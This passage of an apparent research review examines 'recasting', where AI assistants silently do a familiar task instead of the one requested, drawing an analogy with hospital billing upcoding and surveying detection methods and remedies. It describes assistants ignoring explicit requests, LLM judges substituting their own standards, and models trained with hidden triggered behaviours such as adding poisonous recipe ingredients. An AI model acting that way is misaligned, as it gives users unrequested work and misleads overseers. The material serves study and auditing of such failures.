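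The best comparison comes from UCSF, the University of California, San Francisco. Researchers there followed 1,565 physicians through nearly 1.2 million visits between January 2023 and April 2025. The 698 who adopted a scribe billed 5.8% more relative value units, the measure of work that Medicare uses to set doctors' fees. At Medicare rates, this comes to about $3,044 a year for each physician. (The sum seems to assume that they work all 52 weeks.)

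Adopters also saw 2.8% more patients, which accounts for roughly half of the gain. The other half is an increase of about 2.9% in billed work per visit (1.058 divided by 1.028). It could reflect extra services, fuller notes or upcoding, and the lead author, A Jay Holmgren, acknowledges that the study can't separate changes in care from changes in coding. The physicians chose whether to adopt, and all worked for one health system, which benefits if scribes pay for themselves.

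Insurers denied the same proportion of claims from adopters and non-adopters, which UCSF takes as a sign that the notes met insurers' standards. This doesn't show that the diagnoses were correct, because an insurer checking a claim against a note will approve a false diagnosis if the note supports it. A tool that writes longer notes makes such support easier to find.

Other estimates of the financial gain are higher. Bruce (2026) reports in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* that the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a research organisation, concluded that scribes and billing tools are raising healthcare costs. One health system gained $1,004 a month for each provider, or about $12,000 a year. That is four times UCSF's figure but close to the $13,000 a year that one scribe vendor advertises, as Wennberg and colleagues note. The estimates are based on different methods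 and prices, so the gap may mean little.

Vendors have an obvious interest in this, and they describe their tools differently in public debate and in marketing. In public, they say their tools correct years of under-documentation, and they blame the billing system for the trouble, as LaPointe (2026) describes in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. In marketing to hospitals, they promise revenue. One seller of coding software advertises a return of five dollars for every dollar spent, and its case study of the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences reports $5.3 million in new revenue a year. A doctor there told TechTarget that the aim of the hospital's scribe, a different tool, is accurate notes and never upcoding. Both accounts could be true if the hospital had been failing to record many diagnoses.

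Trilliant argues that AI scribes leave a digital record of every visit, which auditors could compare with the bill to check its accuracy. But GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) warns that some tools may not keep the recordings or transcripts. GAO, which examines federal spending for Congress, has less at stake than the insurers or the hospitals. It found few independent studies of accuracy and described the overall effect on spending as uncertain. The paper is a two-page technology briefing and explicitly not an audit, so it adds no new data on either point.

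### The hospitals' reply

In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the American Hospital Association, which represents the organisations that receive the money, calls the insurers' claims unsubstantiated. Its main explanation for the rise in coding intensity is that patients are sicker, because the population is ageing, chronic disease is more common, and simpler cases have moved out of hospital. It also says that AI helps staff code more accurately and that coding guidelines have changed.

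The association's main statistic is a rise of about 5% between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, which it describes as a measure of how sick patients are. The index is an average of the payment weights attached to DRGs, so recording more complications raises it whether or not patients are any sicker. The rise therefore can't show whether patients became sicker, and the insurers' data have the same limitation.

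Ageing also does little to explain the maternity figures, because mothers at one group of hospitals would have had to become much more anaemic in three years while those elsewhere stayed about the same. Fuller records are a better explanation. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, written for coding specialists, notes that only some hospitals' documentation teams review maternity charts, and that those teams often record this type of anaemia, especially after caesarean births. A hospital that started reviewing those charts in 2023 would show a sudden jump with or without AI. That could account for much of the rise from 4.0%, but it would not explain why four in five audited cases at one system failed to meet the criteria.

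Christopher Whaley, an economist at Brown University with a less direct stake, told CNBC that many newly recorded diagnoses are legitimate, according to Bot Mutiny. But some raise the payment without affecting the patient's care. If a hospital records a slightly low blood count that nobody needed to treat, the diagnosis is accurate, but the insurer is right that it made no difference to the care.

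The association also accuses insurers of the reverse, "downcoding", in which an insurer's software reduces the payment for a claim without anyone reading the medical record. It says insurers often back down on appeal. When the insurer chooses the code, borderline patients tend to get the cheaper one. Insurers that run private Medicare plans also profit from the diagnoses they report. *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes*, from the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), recommended that Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Alabama refund an estimated $7 million linked to such diagnoses. The insurer disputed some of the findings. All this makes it unwise to take either side's estimate of the other's upcoding at face value, though it doesn't make the anaemia figures wrong.

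### How far the comparison with assistants goes

Billing and recasting can both reward a particular label in ambiguous cases where an observer sees only the label. A hospital is paid more if it chooses the higher-paying code for the mother with a blood count near the threshold, and the insurer sees only the code. Similarly, an assistant might be rewarded for treating a draft sent with only the word "thoughts?" as a familiar kind of task, such as editing, if the product team sees only how many conversations involved editing.

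The third part of the comparison fits assistants least well. An insurer normally receives only the codes and has to ask for the chart, whereas a grader in reward training usually has both the user's request and the reply. A grader who reads "don't rewrite it" above a rewrite can see the mismatch, as the obstetrician with the chart could. The comparison works better for hurried graders, or for the labels that companies attach to conversations afterwards.

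A hospital can also look up the prices of both codes, and after the 1988 reform it could respond to the new prices as soon as it learned them. An assistant can't look up the rewards for different responses when it answers. If reward training favoured rewrites, the assistant would have picked up a habit that would persist until someone retrained it. Questions of fraud, which take up much of the billing dispute, therefore don't apply to assistants. Neither does the result about physician-owned insurers, because it depends on people knowing who gets the money.

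Recasting a request also does a different kind of harm, because it changes the help the user receives. The hospitals in Dafny's study changed the recorded diagnosis but not the care. A mother whose record wrongly lists anaemia may have received exactly the care she needed, though she pays indirectly through higher premiums, and the false diagnosis may mislead a later doctor.

The natural experiments show that a difference in reward between categories can change how people classify cases, even when the cases haven't changed. This is only limited evidence about assistants, because the experiments don't show that training rewards some types of task more than others, or that a model would respond to such a difference as a hospital does.

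The distinction between coding intensity and upcoding is more useful. If rewrites grew from 20% to 30% of an assistant's replies, users might be asking for more rewrites, just as a hospital's extra anaemia codes might reflect better records. To find out, we would have to compare the replies with the original requests.

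## How recasting can be detected

To detect a recast, an auditor has to compare the task the user set with the task the assistant did, then check whether the reply mentions the difference. A person reading the conversation can often do this in a minute, but popular assistants produce far too many replies for people to read them all. Researchers have tested several methods that could do some of this work, but they tested them on other problems, such as factual errors and mislabelled posts, so using them to find recasts is still a proposal.

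### Paired requests

An auditor could make minimal pairs of everyday requests, as the riddle studies did with puzzles. The auditor gives the assistant the same draft with one of two requests, "improve this" or "which objections does this leave unanswered? Don't rewrite it", and collects 20 replies to each. A reader who can't see the requests then sorts the shuffled replies by the request they seem to answer. If the reader sorts eight of the replies to the objections request under "improve this", the assistant probably rewrote the draft in those eight.

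Because the auditor writes both requests in the pair, there is little doubt about what each one asks for. The method needs no access to the model's internals, and it reveals recasts that a satisfied user would never report. But it covers only requests that somebody thought to write, and it detects only substitutions towards the other request in the pair. For example, if one request asks for objections to a draft and the other asks for a rewrite, the model might answer the first with a list of stylistic weaknesses. The list doesn't look like a rewrite, so a reader matching responses to requests would probably match it to the objections request and miss the recast. Adding a third request, for general feedback on the draft, would help to expose this recast. As with any test of recasting, the auditor also needs a separate measure of how familiar each task is to the model.

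Sorting hundreds of replies is slow, so an auditor might give the job to another model. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested models on a similar task in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. For each of 134 instructions, they found a closely related but different instruction, then paired a weaker model's reply to the original with a usually more polished reply to the related one. The more polished reply is very close to a recast. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 picked the reply that followed the original instruction 64.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Adding a few general rules, such as putting honest execution of the instruction first, raised this to 78.7%. When GPT-4 also wrote its own criteria and a reference answer before judging, it reached 85.4%.

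These pairs are harder than ordinary ones because Zeng and colleagues mostly kept those that had fooled judges based on ChatGPT. GPT-4 is also an old model. But small judges still do poorly. *VERA* (2026) reports scores of 65% and 70% for two specially trained ones on the same benchmark's full set of misleading pairs.

### Reconstructing the request from the reply

Another approach is to show a model only the reply and have it write the request that the reply seems to answer. Software then compares this reconstruction with the real request. If a user asked what objections an opinion piece had missed and the assistant returned a rewritten piece, the reconstruction might be "make this article more persuasive", which is very different from what the user asked.

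*Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) defines a score of this kind, called answer relevance:

answer relevance = (1/N) × Σ cos(reconstructed requestᵢ, real request)

N is the number of reconstructions, and cos is cosine similarity, as in the contamination ratio. If three reconstructions score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the relevance score is their average, 0.7. The score doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. This makes it useful for detecting recasting, because an assistant can do the substitute task very well without doing what the user asked.

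*Ragas* (2023) compared its answer relevance score with human judgement. Annotators chose the more relevant of two answers to the same question, and the score matched their choice in 78% of cases. Two annotators agreed with each other in about 90%. ChatGPT was told to write the less relevant answers incompletely, so the result concerns missing content more than a change of task.

The most detailed tests concern factual errors. In *InterrogateLLM*, Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024) asked models for the cast of a film, the author and year of a book, or the capital of a country. In the fullest version of the method, three models each reconstructed the question five times from the answer. Low average similarity to the original question was treated as a sign of error, on the premise that a wrong cast list tends to lead back to a different film. For films and books, the method's AUROC was between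 0.71 and 0.87. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a lower similarity score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would give 0.5.

*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) retested the method on eight newer models and seven benchmarks that include mathematics, code and tool use. The method's average score for each model was between 0.71 and 0.74, the best result among six methods that need no training, though the paper's own detector, which uses a model's internal activity, scored 0.79 to 0.83. *CCQA* (2025) uses reconstruction to choose between answers. A small model writes several solutions to a problem, and the program keeps the one whose reconstructed question is closest to the original.

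*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) tested whether a reply had fulfilled a request by trying to reconstruct the request from the reply. Most of the method's errors were failures to recognise fulfilled requests. In a search for recasts, these errors would be false alarms. For example, a reply that just says "about 4%" could fulfil a request, but nobody could work out the question from it.

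This method is also likely to miss some cases of recasting. For example, a reply might open with "Here are the objections you haven't answered" but then list long sentences and a flat ending. A model that relies on the opening line will reconstruct the right request, and the reply will pass. The auditor could remove such openings or tell the model to ignore them. Similarity scores may also fail to distinguish requests from prohibitions, because "rewrite this" and "don't rewrite this" share nearly all their words.

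A good first test would reuse the pairs of related instructions from Zeng and colleagues. Researchers already know which reply belongs to which instruction, so they could count how often reconstruction correctly flags a reply that belongs to the other instruction and how often it mistakenly flags the right reply.

### Comparing definitions of a task

An assistant might recast a request because its idea of the task differs from the user's. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) developed a measure of such differences called definition-specific familiarity. They studied toxicity labelling, where a model decides whether a post breaks a rule. The rules vary widely. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), their article about the study, they point out that "you are awful at this" might count as toxic in an online game but not as hate speech,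 because it doesn't target a protected group.

The researchers asked each model a question such as "In your own words, what makes content toxic?" They used six programs to score how close the answer was in meaning to a dataset's official definition, and averaged the scores. Across nine models and six datasets, models with closer definitions labelled more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets. That accounts for about 17% of the remaining variation in accuracy. Models that had memorised the posts better did not label more accurately on any of three measures of memorisation. When the prompt included the official definition, the correlation fell to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because the models then relied less on their own definitions.

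When a model had labelled a post wrongly from the task name alone, adding definitions or examples to the prompt corrected the label only 34.8% of the time. Based on the published counts, this figure appears to include prompts with definitions from the wrong dataset, so it probably isn't a fair measure of how much a good definition helps. Some of the apparent mistakes may also be errors in the human labels.

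Narrow borrowed definitions made the models label too few posts as toxic, and broad ones made them label too many. But the models' average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whether the definition was right or wrong, so an auditor can't use it to find mismatched definitions.

An auditor could adapt this to recasting by asking an assistant what it means to find the objections that an argument leaves unanswered. If the assistant describes making the argument more persuasive, it may be inclined to rewrite. The check needs no conversations and could cover hundreds of tasks in a day. However, it would miss an assistant that describes the task correctly but then does a different one, much as GPT-4 could identify a faulty question when asked but answered it anyway. The evidence is also a correlation from yes-or-no labelling, which is very different from open-ended requests. A poor match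 between the description and the task would therefore be a reason to run paired requests on that task, but would not by itself establish recasting.

### Asking the model about its habits

An auditor could also ask the assistant directly whether it tends to rewrite drafts when users want something else, but models usually answer such questions with stock claims about being helpful. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried to overcome this problem using models with known habits. They used eight versions of one model, seven of which had a hidden behaviour from extra training. One replied in French whenever the prompt contained a rare marker, and another added poisonous ingredients to fish recipes.

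One method records a model's internal activity on its extra training data and on ordinary prompts. The average difference between the two is a direction that represents the habit the model learned from the extra data. The method then trains a small add-on that keeps this direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. A second constraint keeps the model describing the habit in plain English, since otherwise it may start answering in French.

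The researchers asked each of 100 questions about behaviour five times and counted a question as a hit if at least one of the five answers described the right habit. The new method's hit rate averaged 0.66 across the eight versions, compared with 0.39 for an earlier add-on trained on many other models. It named a wrong habit in 29% of all answers, down from 59%. Independent human ratings suggest a smaller improvement, with false reports falling by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7.

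The reports seem to track what the model does. In the French example, the hit rate was at most 0.08 at checkpoints where the model had hardly learned the habit, and above 0.5 once the model had learned it. If the add-on had just repeated the training data, the early hit rate should have been high too.

Self-reports could reveal recasting habits that nobody had thought to test for. But the add-on learned from replies that begin with phrases such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual", which imply that there is something to report. Nearly three in every ten of its answers were false reports, so an auditor would have to check each report against the assistant's real behaviour. The method also needs the model's weights and training data, so only a developer could use it on a commercial assistant. A tendency to rewrite drafts might come from thousands of scattered examples, which would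 make its direction harder to isolate than that of a habit learned from one small dataset.

Self-reports would also fail if training had left the model unable to recognise its own mismatches. The experiments on cultural values raise this possibility.

### Audits borrowed from medical billing

The billing dispute suggests three checks that work on ordinary conversation logs. The most basic is to compare a random sample of replies with the original requests, as the insurer's obstetrician compared anaemia codes with charts. The reviewer should record evidence as well as a verdict, as Tang and colleagues required in their study of coding sessions. Each failure they recorded had to include a quotation tied to a specific message, a sentence on what it showed, a confidence rating of high, medium or low, and whether the agent had broken an explicit instruction or misjudged what the developer meant.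 For recasting, the record would also need to include the task the assistant did instead and any disclosure.

Random sampling gives an unbiased estimate but requires reading many conversations. If 2% of replies are recasts, a sample of 200 will contain about four, which would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.5% to 5%. Estimating the rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 conversations.

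Auditors can save effort by looking for outliers. Suppose an assistant answers questions about drafts with a full rewrite 4% of the time in most languages but 19% of the time in Portuguese. Auditors would start by reading the Portuguese conversations. They couldn't estimate the overall rate from those conversations, because Portuguese was chosen for its unusually high rate. And if the assistant rewrites too often in every language, no language will stand out.

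As a last check, a developer could label user requests and assistant replies using the same list of task categories, then compare how much of each falls under "other". If 8% of requests but only 3% of replies did, the assistant might be turning unusual requests into common ones. The gap could also have harmless causes, since a reply with several parts is easier to fit into a named category. Reviewers could still use the comparison to find conversations worth examining, where the request was labeled "other" and the reply was not.

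### Why most flags could be false alarms

Auditors would naturally want an automatic detector to decide which conversations to read. Even a fairly accurate one would produce mostly false alarms if recasts are rare. Take 10,000 answers, of which 200 are recasts, and a detector that catches 80% of the recasts but wrongly flags 5% of the other answers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
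| Recast | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Not a recast | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 flags are correct, or about one in four. The detector is still useful, because a reviewer who reads the 650 flagged conversations finds 160 recasts, while 650 random conversations would contain about 13. But the detector flags 6.5% of answers, so a developer who reported that share as the recast rate would overstate the true rate, which is 2%.

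Anyone who knows the detector's error rates can correct for this:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of recasts caught − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (6.5% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 2%. This estimate is sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. If the developer believed the rate was 6%, the estimate would drop to 0.7%, and if they believed it was 4%, the estimate would rise to 3.3%. A claim about how common recasting is could therefore depend on a difference of one percentage point in a rate measured on a small sample.

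A detector is more useful where recasts are more likely, such as in conversations where the user has ruled something out. If 10% of the answers in those conversations were recasts, the same detector would correctly flag 800 of every 10,000 answers and wrongly flag 450.

A second detector could also check the flags. If it were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first detector's, 128 recasts and about 25 false alarms would remain, so about five in six of the remaining flags would be correct. But if it made exactly the same errors, all 650 flags would remain, and the auditor would be more confident in them without good reason.

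### Judges with the same preferences

Most automatic detectors use a language model as a judge, and the judge may default to the same familiar reading as the assistant. In an example from *Clarify, Abstain or Answer? (2026)*, a user typed "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" to find out who plays the girl in the 2003 film. A model answered a more obvious question, about the children's names, and said that they have none. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was given the intended answer but still marked the reply correct. This was the only error in a manual check of 30 verdicts, and the reply had made its reading explicit, so it wasn't a silent recast. But it illustrates how a judge can score well overall and still make errors on the cases an auditor is looking for.

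Ambiguous cases seem much harder for judges. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each judged about 97% of all items correctly, but only about 62% and 70% of the ambiguous ones.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested more directly whether judges replace the standard they are given with their own. They took quiz questions, swapped the official answer for a different one, and told judges to grade against the new answer. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about the same as guessing. When the new answer matched what the judge already believed, accuracy hardly changed, so the judges could follow the procedure. Detailed instructions didn't solve the problem.

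By analogy, a judge with a built-in assumption about what people want when they share a draft might grade replies against that assumption instead of the request. The analogy is imperfect because a judge has some reason to distrust a false answer to a science question, but an unusual request isn't false. Newer models also did far better. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% on the same questions, and one Qwen model that fell to 49.3% scored 85.2% in a version that reasons before it answers.

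Using several judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Choosing judges from different companies does not help much either, because their errors were about as correlated as those of judges from the same company in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). In up to 28% of that paper's comparisons between two systems, a test that treated votes as independent found a significant difference, but a test that allowed for shared errors did not.

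None of these studies traces the shared errors to a preference for familiar tasks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and decision models. It lists similar training as one of several possible causes, which its data can't separate.

The effect of a bias towards familiar tasks would depend on the method. A judge with this bias that reads both the request and the reply will miss recasts. In request reconstruction, the same bias could instead cause false alarms, because the model may guess a common request even when the assistant has correctly answered a rare one. Running both methods on the same conversations might reveal the bias. *Correlated Errors* recommends measuring each judge's error rates separately for each model it judges, using cases where the right verdict is known. For recasting, this requires conversations in which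 somebody has established what the user wanted.

### Simulated users

Researchers often have a model play the user so that they know the goal in advance, as in several of the tests with everyday requests. But *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (September 2026) argues that these simulated users behave too much like assistants. They tend to cooperate until the task is done, while a real person might get confused or lose trust and leave, so they make assistants look more successful than they are. They also write longer, more formal messages than real people do, with more explanation.

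Simulated users could hide recasting if they explain their requests more clearly and correct the assistant more patiently than real users do. A simulated user who wants to know which objections a draft has missed may explain this in three careful sentences that are hard to misread, while a real user types "what am I missing?" If the assistant rewrites the draft anyway, the simulated user may restate the goal until it gets the list of objections. The test would then record a success where a real user might have given up or accepted the rewrite.

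The study gave models 735 real conversations, each eight turns long, and asked after every turn whether the user would leave. GPT-5.4 picked the turn at which the user left in 3.9% of conversations, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 10.7%, though a person might find this hard too. Strengthening a direction inside a Qwen model that represents the user's role raised the share of conversations in which it predicted that the user would leave from 48% to 67%, but it never picked the right turn in more than 5.9% of conversations. In simulated tutoring sessions, the same intervention made the simulated students exaggerate their assigned behaviour by an average of 17.9 percentage points. The intervention can therefore make a model act more like a user without making it a good substitute for a particular person.

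### Asking real users

Only the user can settle what an unclear request meant. The person who typed the question about *The Cat in the Hat* would have known that the reply was about the wrong thing, although a judge with the reference answer accepted it. To measure recasting or a detector's error rate, an auditor therefore needs some conversations in which real users have explained what they wanted.

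The best time to ask users what they want is before the conversation, as in the study of computer science students. Each user would write a sentence describing the result they want, and the assistant would see only the prompt. Afterwards, the user and an independent reader would each compare the reply with that sentence. The reader would also compare it with the prompt, since some users recast their own requests before the assistant sees them. The most interesting cases would be those where the user is satisfied but the reader thinks the reply addresses a different task, since these could be recasts the user didn't notice.

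Asking people to write down their goal before a conversation may lead them to write clearer prompts, which would make recasts rarer than in normal use. Some people start without a settled goal, so what they write down would be a guess. Others change their minds for good reasons. For example, a user who asked for objections may see the rewrite and decide that she prefers it. If the researcher asks about her goal only at the end, she may sincerely report that she wanted a rewrite all along. Volunteers who accept the extra work may also be more careful than typical users.

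## Remedies and how well they work

To measure recasting, researchers can ask users what they want before the conversation starts. An assistant can also ask before it replies. Developers can add examples of sincere requests to the training data, steer the model's internal activity, change how the assistant handles uncertainty about a request, put a second model between the user and the assistant, write rules for the assistant, or redesign the product.

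### Asking, stating the reading, or guessing

An assistant that is unsure what a user wants can ask, guess and state its reading, or guess silently. Jo and colleagues describe the choice between asking and going ahead as minimising a total cost:

expected cost of a wrong reply + λ × cost of asking

Here λ is the weight that the developer gives to the user's time and patience. Nobody has good figures for these costs, so take some invented ones. A question costs the user 10 seconds. A wrong reply costs two minutes, because the user has to work out what went wrong. If the reply opens by stating its reading, the user spends 3 seconds on that line but recovers from a wrong guess in 40 seconds. The average loss in seconds is then:

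| Chance that the guess is wrong | Guess silently | Guess and state the reading | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4 | 3.8 | 10 |
| 10% | 12 | 7 | 10 |
| 40% | 48 | 19 | 10 |

Asking is worthwhile only when the guess would be wrong more than 17.5% of the time, and guessing silently is worthwhile only when it would be wrong less than about 4% of the time. But the figures in the silent column apply only if the user notices the mistake. A user who doesn't notice may publish her opinion piece with the gap still in it, which is a good reason to state the reading even when a wrong guess is unlikely.

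The user with the bus draft said what she wanted and ruled out a rewrite, so a clarifying question would waste her time. The assistant could open by saying that it has listed objections the draft leaves unanswered and hasn't changed the text, then give those objections, including the one about who pays. If it had rewritten the draft anyway and honestly said so in the first line, she could stop reading there. If she had written only "thoughts?", a clarifying question would be justified, and she could answer it in one word.

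An assistant that states how it interpreted a request may still recast it, but the statement can make the recast visible to the user. This works only if the statement is accurate, and an assistant that can't tell style complaints from objections will mislabel the feedback it lists.

### Training a model to ask

Ordinary reward training scores one reply at a time, which does little to encourage clarifying questions. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. Another began with questions about the details. A reward for helpfulness scored the code higher, which looked more complete but was wrong.

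CollabLLM scores a reply by what happens afterwards. Another model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns, and the reward is an average over several such continuations:

reward for a reply = average of (task success − length penalty + rating of the interaction)

When the simulation ran two or three turns ahead, this reward strongly favoured the question.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the ordinary model, the trained one, or one that was only prompted to ask questions. Compared with the ordinary model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut writing time by 10.4%. People using the prompted version took about 6% longer than those using the ordinary model, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". Everyone had to stay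 for at least eight turns, so the study couldn't measure how many users would have left after the second question.

The training also made the model ask when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions, some ambiguous and some clear, the models asked for clarification at these rates:

| | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when the question was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
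| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 16% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CollabLLM | 53% | 28% |

If one request in ten were ambiguous, CollabLLM would ask about 300 questions per 1,000 requests, roughly 250 of them unnecessary. GPT-4o would ask about 55 questions but miss 85 of the 100 ambiguous requests. The newer GPT-5.4 also asked almost no questions in the tests with vague shopping requests.

Later methods try to reward only useful questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) proposes a separate reward for each question. A fixed reference model predicts the right answer twice, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once without it, and the reward is higher if the reply improves the prediction. In *Reasoning While Asking* (2026), a model rewarded too heavily for brevity cut its exchanges short and became less accurate on complex problems.

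Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, start from a standard idea in decision theory:

value of a question = expected quality of the result after hearing the answer − expected quality without it

Researchers removed up to 15 details from descriptions of photographs and trained Qwen3-8B to recover them by questioning a simulated user who had the full description. When the model could ask one question per missing detail, it recovered 78.2% of the details, up from 27.7% before training. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered 13.6%, compared with 14.8% before training, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than guessing better.

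In a later test, 76 people described target pictures to an assistant that kept asking questions until they stopped answering. The trained assistant's descriptions led to images closer to the target. With the trained assistant, participants answered an average of 2.81 questions per picture instead of 4.90 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. But each question was about 21 words longer, and the average exchange grew from 195 words to 267. The study did not measure effort, so it is unclear whether this felt like less work.

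The model was also poor at deciding when to stop asking questions. In simulations where it could choose when to stop, the share of missing details it recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower than when it had to ask one question per detail.

Limiting the number of questions is a blunter solution, but it seems to work quite well. Zhang (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested eight models on customer-service tasks and measured the burden on users with a score that gives more weight to questions that are hard to read or not worth asking. Limiting the models to between one and three questions cut this burden by 36% to 73% and preserved 86% to 94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions. When people judged which of two conversations with the same number of questions took more effort, the score matched their choice 75% of the time.

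*Asking What Matters* (2026) studied software tasks and found that users can best answer clarifying questions that are specific, narrow and grounded in evidence. A small model trained on these findings matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) found that some models reach the right intent reasonably often but score badly when the test penalizes unnecessary turns. A developer who looks only at the success rate could therefore choose an assistant that people find tiresome.

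Even a good question is useless if the model then mishandles the reply, which *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies as the remaining bottleneck.

### Questions can make users less careful

Most of this research treats annoyance and lost time as the drawbacks of asking users questions. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found another in *Is That Clear?*. They had 180 people use a chat assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Half of the participants answered two questions about their preferences before each reply. The researchers had prepared the replies in advance, and two of the three replies each participant received broke a requirement stated in the task.

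In one task, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether the user would rather install it themselves or have someone else do it. The faulty reply fit that choice but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
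| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Only 17% of participants agreed that answering the questions took extra effort, and participants also felt better understood. But the questions made them more likely to accept replies, whether correct or faulty. The gap in acceptance rates between correct and faulty replies was about the same in both groups (22 and 24 points), so the questions don't seem to have made people worse at telling the two apart.

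The effect was strongest when the fault concerned a topic the assistant had asked about. Participants accepted 60% of these replies, compared with 43% of replies with other faults. After settling who would install the lock, they may have felt that installation was dealt with, or the reply may have looked right because it reflected their choice. Zheng and colleagues can't separate these explanations.

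The study fixed the number of faulty replies in advance, and a useful question should reduce that number, so the results don't show that questions leave users worse off. If the acceptance rates carried over to real use, questions would have to prevent more than a quarter of faulty replies for users to accept fewer of them overall (39 ÷ 52 = 0.75). A question that settles what "thoughts?" means could easily do that. A question about tone would leave the assistant just as likely to rewrite the wrong thing, and could make the recast harder to spot.

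### Goals that users have not finished

Asking a question can reveal a user's goal only if the user has one. The participants in the picture study could look at their target the whole time, but many real users have no such target yet. Jo and colleagues attribute this to people preferring quick results to planning, not knowing what kinds of help an assistant could give, and struggling to put into words what they know intuitively. The product's design also contributes, since an empty text box encourages users to type a single request and a flat subscription makes another prompt feel free.

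On this view, an assistant can read a prompt faithfully and still do damage. It may make decisions that the user hasn't thought about yet, which Jo and colleagues call premature execution. Its first attempt may also limit what the user later considers, which they call anchoring. Someone who asks for an essay on free buses before deciding what she thinks could end up defending whatever the assistant argued.

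When tested on scenarios in writing, education and personal advice, CollabLLM often produced polished text before the user had made the important decisions. STaR-GATE, an earlier method for teaching models to ask questions, tended to ask generic questions that delayed any help. These are illustrative examples, with no count of how often each failure occurs. They also contrast with Wu and colleagues' study, where one participant praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of", so some questions apparently do help people form a goal.

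Jo and colleagues propose that an assistant first identify the type of task, then infer how far along the user is, and then choose what to do. For an essay, it might ask about the main idea at the start and write a draft once the user has an outline. They haven't built or tested this system.

Inferring the user's task and stage could cause recasting as well as prevent it. A system that receives a complete opinion piece might conclude that the writer is ready to polish it, when she wants to go back to the argument. A student who asks for the solution to a problem might get a lesson instead. The lesson may well be better for the student, but it isn't the task the student requested, and teaching is surely a familiar category. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that the same request could come from an engineer who just needs the answer. They want the interface to show the inferred task and stage and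 let users backtrack, so that users could at least see a substitution.

Their proposed score for premature execution also shows how far that problem differs from recasting. It multiplies how firmly the assistant commits to a task, how unclear the user's goal is, and how much revision follows. The user with the bus draft had a perfectly clear goal, so the unwanted rewrite would score zero.

### A mediator that rewrites the request

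In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put another language model between the user and the assistant, without changing either. This mediator reads the conversation so far and writes one complete request in the first person, which the assistant then carries out. The mediator follows a short list of rules, which another model produced by comparing failed conversations with complete, successful versions of the same requests, using five examples for each kind of task.

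The researchers tested the method on code, database queries, software actions and mathematics, with simulated users who revealed their requirements a piece at a time. The average scores were:

| | Complete request in one message | Request in pieces | Request in pieces, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

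The mediator recovered between 55% and 62% of what each model had lost. For GPT-4o-mini, a plain summary of the conversation raised the score by only about one point, and a tool that stores facts about the user raised it by about three. So besides a reminder of what the user said, an assistant needs the pieces put together into a task.

Liu and colleagues' explanation for the losses closely resembles the theory of familiar readings. They argue that when the conversation leaves the intent uncertain, the model falls back on what an average user would want, and that a larger model will only do this more confidently. Their own results count against the claim about larger models. The pieces given in the conversation together contained everything in the complete request, and the mediator asked the user for nothing more, so a better assistant could presumably have combined them without help.

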